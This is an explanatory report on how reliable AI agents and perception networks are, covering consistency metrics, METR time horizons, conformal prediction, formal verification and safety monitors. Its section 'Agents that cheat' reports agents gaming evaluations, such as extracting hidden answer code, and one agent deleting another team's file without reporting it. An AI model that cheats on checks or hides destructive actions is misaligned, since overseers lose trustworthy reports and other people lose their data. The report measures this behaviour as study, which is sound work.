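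Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording by dividing an agent's accuracy on paraphrased instructions, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription", by its accuracy on the originals. They calculate similar ratios for faults in the agent's tools and for changes in data formats.

Rabanser and colleagues test calibration by comparing an agent's stated confidence with its success rate. A calibrated agent may still be unable to predict which tasks it will fail. If it completes 80 percent of all tasks and gives its confidence as 80 percent every time, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence scores don't show which answers to check. The researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. On this measure, the agent in the example does no better than chance.

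The last group of measures covers severity. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average harm when it does, counting low-severity harm as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. Low-severity violations in 10 percent of tasks therefore count the same as high-severity ones in 2.5 percent. Because such averages can hide rare disasters, the researchers keep safety out of their overall score and treat it as a separate constraint.

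### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench. The other 24 were left out because other researchers had found errors in them.

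Each model attempted every task five times, with its randomness setting at zero where the developer allowed it. Outcomes still varied, partly because a busy server may do the same calculations in a different order, which changes the rounding. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, and they made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent.

Accuracy rose much faster than the overall reliability score, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Models often failed tasks they had completed on another run. Across runs, they tended to choose similar kinds of actions but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when only the wording of the request changed.

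Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. The newest models also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and most violations had low or moderate severity. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability comes from how reliability is defined. Engineers usually count higher accuracy as higher reliability, but Rabanser and colleagues deliberately measure only the other aspects of reliability. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now completes it half the time drops from 1 to 0 on their measure of consistent outcomes, although it has become more useful. If accuracy doubles from 40 to 80 percent on the original wording and from 36 to 72 percent on paraphrases, the robustness ratio stays at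 0.9. The results therefore mean that the remaining failures are still erratic, not that agents fail as often as they did in 2024.

The τ-bench evidence is also thin, since a single task accounts for almost 4 percentage points. Still, erratic failures matter a great deal. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that completes 90 percent of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable when it works alone.

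### Task length at a given success rate

Longer tasks offer more opportunities to fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the nonprofit evaluator updates as it tests new models, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs for it. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve:

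p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon is h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Agents usually work several times faster than people, so the horizon describes task difficulty rather than the time the agent spends.

In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, has a 50 percent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks of that length. METR's figures imply an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, so raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent shortens the task length about tenfold.

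These estimates are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50 percent horizon. The test has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Excluding the roughly 15 percent of tasks that are public lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The test no longer measures newer models reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI R&D-relevant capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The Opus 4.6 figures therefore understate what the best models can now do. The tenfold ratio may be less out of date, since METR finds that the 50 and 80 percent horizons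 have grown at very similar rates.

Real work is often less tidy than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. Naam extrapolates METR's 80 percent horizon for the leading models to 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

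The 26.7 hours comes from a general index of AI capability rather than a direct test, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. The true gap could therefore be much smaller. But METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard the research organisation Epoch AI sets for its employees.

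### A constant chance of failure per minute

METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Anyone who needs that level of reliability has to estimate the horizon from a model of how failures arise.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one. An agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying during each second. This would happen if a task consisted of many steps, any of which could end the attempt. The chance of success then halves with every additional h of task length:

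S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The longest task on which the agent succeeds with probability p is therefore

t = h · log₂(1/p)

For an agent that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks, h is 600 minutes. At 99 percent success, log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145, so t is 8.7 minutes. At 99.99 percent, the level that SIL 4 requires of an emergency shutdown, t is about five seconds.

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data using a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change as a task goes on:

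S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's model. If κ is below 1, the failure rate per minute falls with time. *The Half-Life Tax* gives Hamilton's estimates as about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for humans. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that the rate probably declines. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours, the longest tasks at each level of success are:

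| Required success | Constant rate (κ = 1) | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 h 13 min | 2 h 50 min | 1 h 31 min |
| 90% | 1 h 31 min | 1 h 14 min | 26 min |
| 99% | 8.7 min | 5.4 min | 31 seconds |

A falling failure rate helps on tasks longer than the 50 percent horizon. On a twenty-hour task, the agent would succeed 35 percent of the time with κ at 0.6, compared with 25 percent under a constant failure rate. But safety-critical uses need high success rates, and the nine-minute figure is too optimistic for those.

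Opus 4.6 departs from the constant rate in the same direction. Ord's original model would give it an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 52 minutes, over three times METR's estimate. Errors in the estimated task lengths explain part of this gap, because they tend to raise the 50 percent horizon and lower the 80 percent one. METR's rough correction for these errors gives a 50 percent horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes. From that corrected 50 percent horizon, a constant rate would still predict an 80 percent horizon of 2 hours 27 minutes.

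Differences between tasks could produce the same pattern even if the failure rate were constant within each task. If an agent regularly fails at some kinds of work, it will fail many of those tasks even when they are short, and making them longer will add few failures. METR reports that GPT-5, with a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its chance of succeeding six times in a row on a random task of that length was therefore at least about a third, compared with 1.6 percent if each run had an independent 50 percent chance of success.

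METR also found that models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and Hamilton argues that even the best systems have a minimum rate of random error. An agent that failed 2 percent of trivial tasks would have no 99 percent horizon. These failures also distort the estimated horizons at lower success rates. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated 80 percent horizon almost doubled, but its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

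If there is no such floor, steady progress would eventually produce high reliability on long tasks. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50 percent horizon, which has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. At that rate, going from nine minutes to ten hours at 99 percent success would take about six doublings, or a little over two years. With κ at 0.6, it would take about ten doublings, or three and a half years. Nobody has measured the 99 percent trend, so these estimates are a reason to collect the data but not reliable forecasts. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an agent fails less than 1 percent of the time takes 299 runs without a failure.

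### Agents that cheat

An agent can also get a passing score without doing the task. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated that cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate.

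Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

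GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists cheating rates of 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The highest of these rates is almost 80 times the lowest, so no single failure rate describes current language models. The low rates also indicate that training agents by reward doesn't have to produce frequent cheating. Within five months, OpenAI went from the highest rate that METR had detected to the lowest in Gray Swan's comparison. The tests differ, but this suggests that developers can reduce a particular kind of failure quickly once they work on it. Even 0.8 percent, or one run in 125, would be far too often for an agent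 with access to a hospital's records or a company's payments.

### Perception networks in changed conditions

Networks that recognise images or sounds usually perform one short task over and over, so the main threat to their reliability is distribution shift. Even a change in how often each condition occurs can raise the error rate. Suppose a network identifies road users correctly in 99 percent of images taken in clear weather and 90 percent of those taken in snow. If 1 percent of the test images show snow, its measured error rate is 1.1 percent. In a region where 30 percent of images show snow, the same network's error rate is 3.7 percent.

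Engineers can correct for such a shift if they know the error rate in each condition and how common each condition will be. They can't do this for conditions missing from the test, so the network itself would have to detect when its answer is unreliable, allowing a person or another system to take over.

### Declining to answer

In selective prediction, a network answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate among the answers but leaves more inputs unanswered. Suppose a network makes 30 errors on 1,000 images, and 24 of those errors are among the 100 images with the lowest confidence. Leaving those 100 images unanswered cuts the error rate from 3 percent to 0.7 percent, or 6 errors in 900 answers.

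How much a network gains from declining to answer depends on discrimination, because a confidence threshold can filter out only low-confidence errors. If 2 of the 30 errors have the highest possible confidence, no threshold removes them. Discrimination has not improved on GAIA, which is a bad sign for agents that are supposed to ask for help when they need it. Better calibration alone would not fix this, since a calibrated model can still state falsehoods.

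Confidence is also least dependable on unfamiliar inputs. An image classifier typically converts its scores into probabilities that add up to 1 over the labels it knows. A high probability means only that one label fits much better than the others, and that label may still fit poorly. This is how ordinary networks could confidently classify Salvatore and colleagues' noise images as cats.

### Conformal prediction

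Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It works with any trained network and needs labelled examples that were not used in training.

1. For each of these examples, calculate a score for how badly the network did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate α, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold q is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
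3. For a new input, include every label whose score is at most q.

With 999 examples and α at 1 percent, q is the 990th score. If the new input and the 999 examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, the score of the new input's true label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It is therefore among the lowest 990, and the true label is in the set, with a probability of at least 99 percent. In general,

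P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds regardless of the network's quality. A poor network satisfies it by producing large sets, such as "pedestrian, cyclist, lamp post or shadow", which may be of little use in deciding whether a car should brake.

The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. If 90 percent of the images are taken in daytime and their sets always contain the right label, the sets for night images can miss the right label 10 percent of the time without violating a 99 percent guarantee, so someone who drives only at night would have ten times the stated error rate.

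Distribution shift breaks the assumption of exchangeable data, as does an attacker who chooses the input. Even successive frames from one camera share the same street and weather, so they are not exchangeable with examples collected on other days. If engineers know how much more or less common each kind of input has become, they can reweight the examples to restore the guarantee, but reweighting cannot make up for kinds of input that the examples lack.

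Very low error rates also require a lot of data. With fewer than 1/α − 1 labelled examples, there are too few scores to set a threshold, and the method has to include every label. An α of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 examples, and one in a billion requires almost a billion.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A novelty detector tries to recognise inputs that differ from anything in the training data, whatever label the network would give them. One common method compares the network's internal activations for a new image with those for the training images, and flags the image if even the closest match is too different. Another trains several networks separately and treats disagreement as a warning. Both can fail if the networks have learned to ignore the feature that makes the input unusual. For example, a network that detects cows by the grass beneath them may produce activations for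 a tractor in a meadow that are similar to those for its training images.

Engineers often test a novelty detector on a second collection of images that stands in for unfamiliar inputs. A detector trained on road scenes may easily flag pictures of handwritten digits but miss an overturned lorry. The result therefore applies only to the kinds of novelty included in the test.

False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95 percent of those while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the familiar ones. It raises about 105 false alarms for every correct one. On a camera that classifies ten images a second, it would raise a false alarm roughly every ten seconds. Requiring several flagged frames in a row would remove some false alarms but delay the response to a real hazard.

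## Mathematical proofs about trained networks

A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing, whereas a proof can cover every input in a region, including inputs that no attacker has thought of. Researchers call this guarantee certified robustness and measure it by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out a different answer under any change to the input within a stated limit. A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

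### Bounds, cases and counterexamples

One way to get a guarantee is to analyse the network's arithmetic. Many networks alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Once a program fixes which ReLU units output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula whose maximum is easy to find. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) reduced the work by splitting a unit into its two cases only when the proof required it. This verification problem is NP-complete (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, *No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025), so no known method is fast on every network.

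Later programs compute bounds first and split cases only where the bounds are too loose. For example, take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two units, and one output y:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(2x − 1), y = a − b

Suppose that y must never exceed 0.6.

1. **Intervals.** Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 1. This bound is loose because a reaches 1 only when x is 1, and b is then 1 as well.
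2. **Straight lines.** Over this range, a is at most (x + 1)/2, and b is at least s(2x − 1) for any slope s from 0 to 1. With s at 1/4, the terms in x cancel and y is at most 0.75.
3. **Splitting.** If x is negative or zero, both units output zero and so does the network. If x is positive, a equals x exactly, and a slope of 1/2 gives a bound of 0.5. Both cases are below 0.6, which completes the proof.

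If the limit were 0.4, no proof would exist. The program would instead find a counterexample, x = 0.5, where y is 0.5. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

The leading program, α,β-CROWN, works this way on a much larger scale. The α stands for adjustable slopes like s, which the program tunes to tighten the bounds. The β stands for additional numbers that incorporate the case splits into the bounds. The program processes many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

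### Aircraft collision avoidance

The standard test for these programs is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units, five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft and the one it might hit, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. Because the inputs have a physical meaning, engineers can write requirements for the networks, such as that they must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

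There are ten such requirements. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 cases to check. In 2017, some checks took days and others never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the 13 programs entered in July settled all 186 cases, each within the 116-second limit. α,β-CROWN needed less than three seconds for nearly all of them. The programs proved that the requirement holds in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. A counterexample is also useful because it gives engineers a specific situation in which they must not rely on the network.

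### How large a network can be

α,β-CROWN won the competition, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 percent. Its results varied with the type of network.

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
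| Tiny ImageNet image network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall share depends heavily on which questions people submitted. Sentence classifiers with a single small hidden layer account for almost a third of the total, while designers removed the easiest questions from the CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and transformer tests.

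A network's operations, as well as its size, affect how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every question about VGG-16, although there were only 18 and some let the attacker change just one pixel. It left 77 questions open on transformers with about 1/2,000 as many parameters, because transformers multiply quantities together and straight lines bound the products poorly. The National Academies, referring to the 2023 competition, judged verification "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception networks. They consider it infeasible to scale existing methods enough to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots.

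The verification programs contain mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The organisers can test a counterexample by running the network, but they have no similar check for a claimed proof. One program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions and got full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. It gave ten wrong answers on other tests. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

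### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. To classify an image, a computer makes many copies, adds random noise to each, and runs the network on all of them. The most common answer wins. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this vote can withstand. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half, no change shorter than

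R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ at 0.5 and p at 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16.

For two classes, the proof goes as follows:

1. The network labels a share p of the noisy copies "dog". The proof uses no other fact about the network.
2. An attacker who moves the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance.
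3. Of all networks that fit the first step, the one that loses the most "dog" votes divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its share of "dog" votes falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).
4. That share stays above one half as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The theorem holds for a network of any size or design. It can't be improved without more information about the network, because the worst case in step 3 could be what actually happens.

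A radius of 1.16 is small. With brightness values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker could switch one value from fully dark to fully bright, or change all 150,528 values of a typical photograph equally, by less than 1/255 each.

The true p is unknown, so the computer has to estimate it from a sample. With 10,000 noisy copies and a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, even a unanimous vote proves only that p is at least 0.9993. That limits R to about 1.6 when σ is 0.5. Reaching 3.0 at the same noise level would take about 7 billion copies. By contrast, reducing the chance of error to one in a billion only triples the number of copies needed for a unanimous vote to prove the same lower bound on p.

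More noise also allows larger radii, but it makes the images harder to recognise. Newer systems therefore pass each noisy copy through a second network that removes most of the noise before classification. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 and 37 percent at 1.0. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) report 64.4 and 52.4 percent at the same radii for a system with such a denoiser. Their system classified 74.4 percent of unaltered images correctly. Computing a certificate with the standard method took 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a powerful graphics card, far too long for a camera that classifies ten images a second.

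### Networks designed for proof

Designers can also build a network so that it is easy to calculate a bound on how much the network can magnify a change in its input. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives such a bound, but it is usually too loose to be useful. If each of 20 layers could double a change, the bound would allow a million-fold magnification, even if no real input came close to that. The bound becomes much tighter if every layer preserves distances, as a rotation does.

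*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduced a way to keep layers in this form during training that takes little compute. Most earlier networks of this kind had no more than 32 million parameters, and enlarging them soon stopped helping. LipNeXt has one to two billion parameters, and its certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 is up to 8 percentage points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz-based networks. Its guarantees involve no sampling. However, the method cannot certify existing language models, because it requires a special design that leaves out attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different parts of their input.

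### The gap between proof and attack

On CIFAR-10, with the attacker again limited to changes of 8/255 per value, one of the strongest certified networks that Ladner and colleagues describe has a certified accuracy of 35.5 percent. The best network on the public leaderboard has 75.3 percent accuracy under attack. The certified network also misclassifies 43 percent of unaltered images, compared with 6.4 percent for the leaderboard network.

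More computing time would barely narrow this gap. The verification program ran out of time on only 1.3 percent of the certified network's test images, so verifying all of them would raise the score to at most 36.8 percent. Most of the loss comes from the training, which favours networks that are easy to bound over accurate ones. With a smaller limit of 2/255, the same type of network reaches 66 percent certified accuracy. A wider version is more accurate on ordinary images, but the program timed out on 14 percent of the test images, so computing time does matter for that network.

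Smoothing does worse at 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by that amount gives a total length of 1.74, and Sun and colleagues certify only 8.8 percent of images at a radius of 1.75. The comparison is somewhat unfair to smoothing, because a ball of that radius also contains many changes outside the standard attack's limits. Still, a program that labelled every image "cat" would do slightly better, with a certified accuracy of 10 percent at every radius, because a tenth of the test images are cats and no attack can change its answer. For this reason, *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) recommends always reading certified accuracy together with ordinary accuracy.

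Certified scores are also comparable only when they use the same measure of distance. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified score of 84.3 percent on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, but this radius limits the sum of the changes to an image. An attacker who altered every value in the image could shift them by an average of only 0.00016. The method also replaces the network with a local linear approximation, whereas the theorem of Cohen and colleagues assumes nothing about the network.

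### The specification problem

A certificate guarantees that a network's answer stays the same under small changes to the input, not that the answer is correct. If a network mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, a valid certificate may show that it will make the same mistake on every slightly altered version of the image. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, which researchers can identify because people have labelled the test images, but a car on the road has no such labels for what its cameras record.

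The region around each image is also usually a simple mathematical shape, which leaves out real changes such as new weather. Engineers can define the region by physical movement instead. One of the competition's tests was to prove that an indoor robot's network gives the same answer when its camera moves slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 cases, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

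Another approach is to attach a second network that generates realistic changes, then verify the two networks together. Six programs settled all 72 such properties for slanted handwriting, proving 64 and refuting 8. These proofs cover every image that the generator can produce within the stated range. They cover real handwriting only as far as the generator reproduces it, and nobody has verified that it does.

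For "pedestrian", the obstacle is more basic, because nobody can specify exactly which images show one. With such a specification, the network would be unnecessary. *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because they typically have no mathematical form. Safety also depends on circumstances. In that report's example, a robot spilling water matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs care.

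A "harmful request" is at least as hard to define. The competition attempted something similar with two sentence classifiers, one that recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human and one that deals with medical questions. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifiers had to prove or disprove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN disproved it for 61 percent of the boxes.

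Some of those counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence that anyone could write. A proof doesn't cover rewordings outside the box, and a determined attacker would look for those. It also doesn't cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers.

### Real arithmetic and real hardware

Most proofs apply to a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round, so the order of operations can change the result. In one common number format and rounding mode, calculating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in an order that changes from run to run.

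Szász and colleagues turned this into an attack. They built networks containing sums of this kind, which detect how the computer is calculating and change the network's behaviour to match. A correct proof can confirm that such a network is safe with exact arithmetic, yet the same network misbehaves on the target machine. The attack worked against every verification program they tested. It requires a malicious supplier, so it threatens customers who ask for a proof because they don't trust the supplier. In an honestly trained network, rounding would normally matter only for inputs very close to the border between two answers.

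*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already found adversarial images that complete verifiers had wrongly ruled out. It recommends modelling the rounding in both the verifier and the deployed network, or using networks with simplified arithmetic that avoids the problem. The competition had a related flaw until this year. Its tolerance for rounding meant that judges could accept both one program's proof of a property and another's refutation of it. The 2026 rules remove most of this ambiguity, but the answer in borderline cases still depends on the software that runs the network.

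### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending proof from single networks to an AI system's effects on the world. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not.

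The approach is attractive because it aims to guarantee the outcomes people care about, such as a car not hitting anyone. The stability of the car's image network under small pixel changes matters only indirectly. The verifier also may not have to analyse a huge network. It could check each plan the network proposes and reject those it cannot prove safe, which would avoid some of the limits on network size.

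The main objection is that the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Suppose the model assumes that a car's brakes slow it by 7 metres per second every second. A verifier can then prove that a car travelling at 20 metres per second stops within 29 metres. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second. It would then need 200 metres to stop, even though the proof contains no error, because the assumption about the brakes is false.

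The same applies to probabilities. If the verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most ε when the world model is adequate, and the model is inadequate with probability δ, the overall limit is

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a billion and δ is one in a thousand, the limit is about one in a thousand, and reducing ε further would barely lower it. Nobody can prove a value for δ, because that would require another model of the world.

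Dalrymple and colleagues answer part of this objection. Their world model doesn't have to be complete, but it should err on the side of caution where it is uncertain, for example by allowing for ice at all times. But a car that must always be able to stop within 30 metres could then drive at only 28 kilometres an hour, compared with 74 if the model assumed a dry road. This caution works best in narrow, well-understood settings, such as a fenced-off area where a machine operates. An assistant that writes to strangers would need a reliable model of how people respond to what they read, which no one has.

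### Proofs written by AI

Experts used to have to write large formal proofs line by line, which was a strong argument against any plan that depended on them. That argument has become much weaker in 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks. Further computer checks by an outside mathematician also confirmed the result, as Michael Rubinstein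 reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

AI also writes verification software. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the program Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It came second in the 2026 competition, with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344, and unlike the winner it gave no wrong answers. Sun and colleagues also used a computer to check the theory behind their guarantees, by formalizing all the theorems in their smoothing paper in Lean.

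The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines, and mathematicians had agreed on its exact meaning for more than a century. A reader who trusts Lean has to check only those lines and can ignore the other 17 million. Most safety problems have no such short, agreed statement. A statement that a driverless car is safe would have to define pedestrians, roads, weather and acceptable risk. An AI could draft these definitions, but Lean can check only whether a proof establishes a statement. People would still have to judge whether the statement describes the real world and expresses what they want.

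Better provers also cannot prove that a network has a property it lacks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for more than a third of the questions it settled, and those networks need better training or a different design. AI-written proofs should help most where a precise requirement already exists and the obstacle was the effort of proving it, as with cryptographic software, the verification programs themselves, and much of the conventional code that surrounds a network.

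## Building a dependable system around an undependable network

Engineers routinely build systems that fail less often than their parts. They duplicate parts, combine sensors that work on different physical principles, add monitors that can take control, and limit what each part can do. These methods are attractive for neural networks because they don't require any part to be perfect, but the safeguards must still work when the network fails.

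### A failure budget

Suppose a driverless car meets a critical event, such as a person stepping into the road, once in ten hours. Its network misses one of these events in 10,000. A runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the network's outputs and can apply the brakes, misses one in 100 of the events that the network misses. The system then fails at a rate of

0.1 per hour × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁷ per hour

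or once in ten million hours. Without the monitor, it would fail once in 100,000 hours.

The last factor is the most doubtful, because whatever defeats the network may also defeat the monitor. Thick fog, for example, could hide the person from both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If a tenth of the network's misses also blind the monitor, and the monitor misses one in 100 of the rest, the share it misses is

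0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

The system now fails about 11 times as often, or roughly once every 920,000 hours. A better monitor would hardly help, because even if it missed only one in 10,000 of the remaining events, the system would still fail about once every million hours. To reduce failures much further, engineers would have to remove the common cause.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general formula for two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂ whose errors have correlation ρ:

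P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Even a small correlation between the network's errors and the monitor's can push the system past its allowed failure rate. If the network errs once in 10,000 cases and the monitor once in 100, a correlation of 0.01 makes joint failures 11 times as frequent as they would be if the errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.1, the monitor would catch almost none of the network's misses.

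The budget also covers only chance events. An attacker can create critical events at will and search for ones that the network misses, so the first two factors offer little protection. That leaves the monitor, which helps only against attacks that don't fool it too.

### Different sensors and duplicate channels

Using different kinds of sensors removes some shared causes of failure. A camera records light, radar sends out radio waves, and lidar times the reflections of laser pulses. Fog that blinds a camera has little effect on radar. But if one network combines all three signals, an error in that network can cancel the benefit.

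Duplicate channels can also detect a fault when their outputs disagree, although the disagreement doesn't show which channel is wrong. Knight and Leveson describe two such systems in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected itself, and the crew could still fly and land safely. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red whenever the results differed.

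Neither system protects against a mistake that both programs make. Hardware has the same problem. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

### A monitor with a verified fallback

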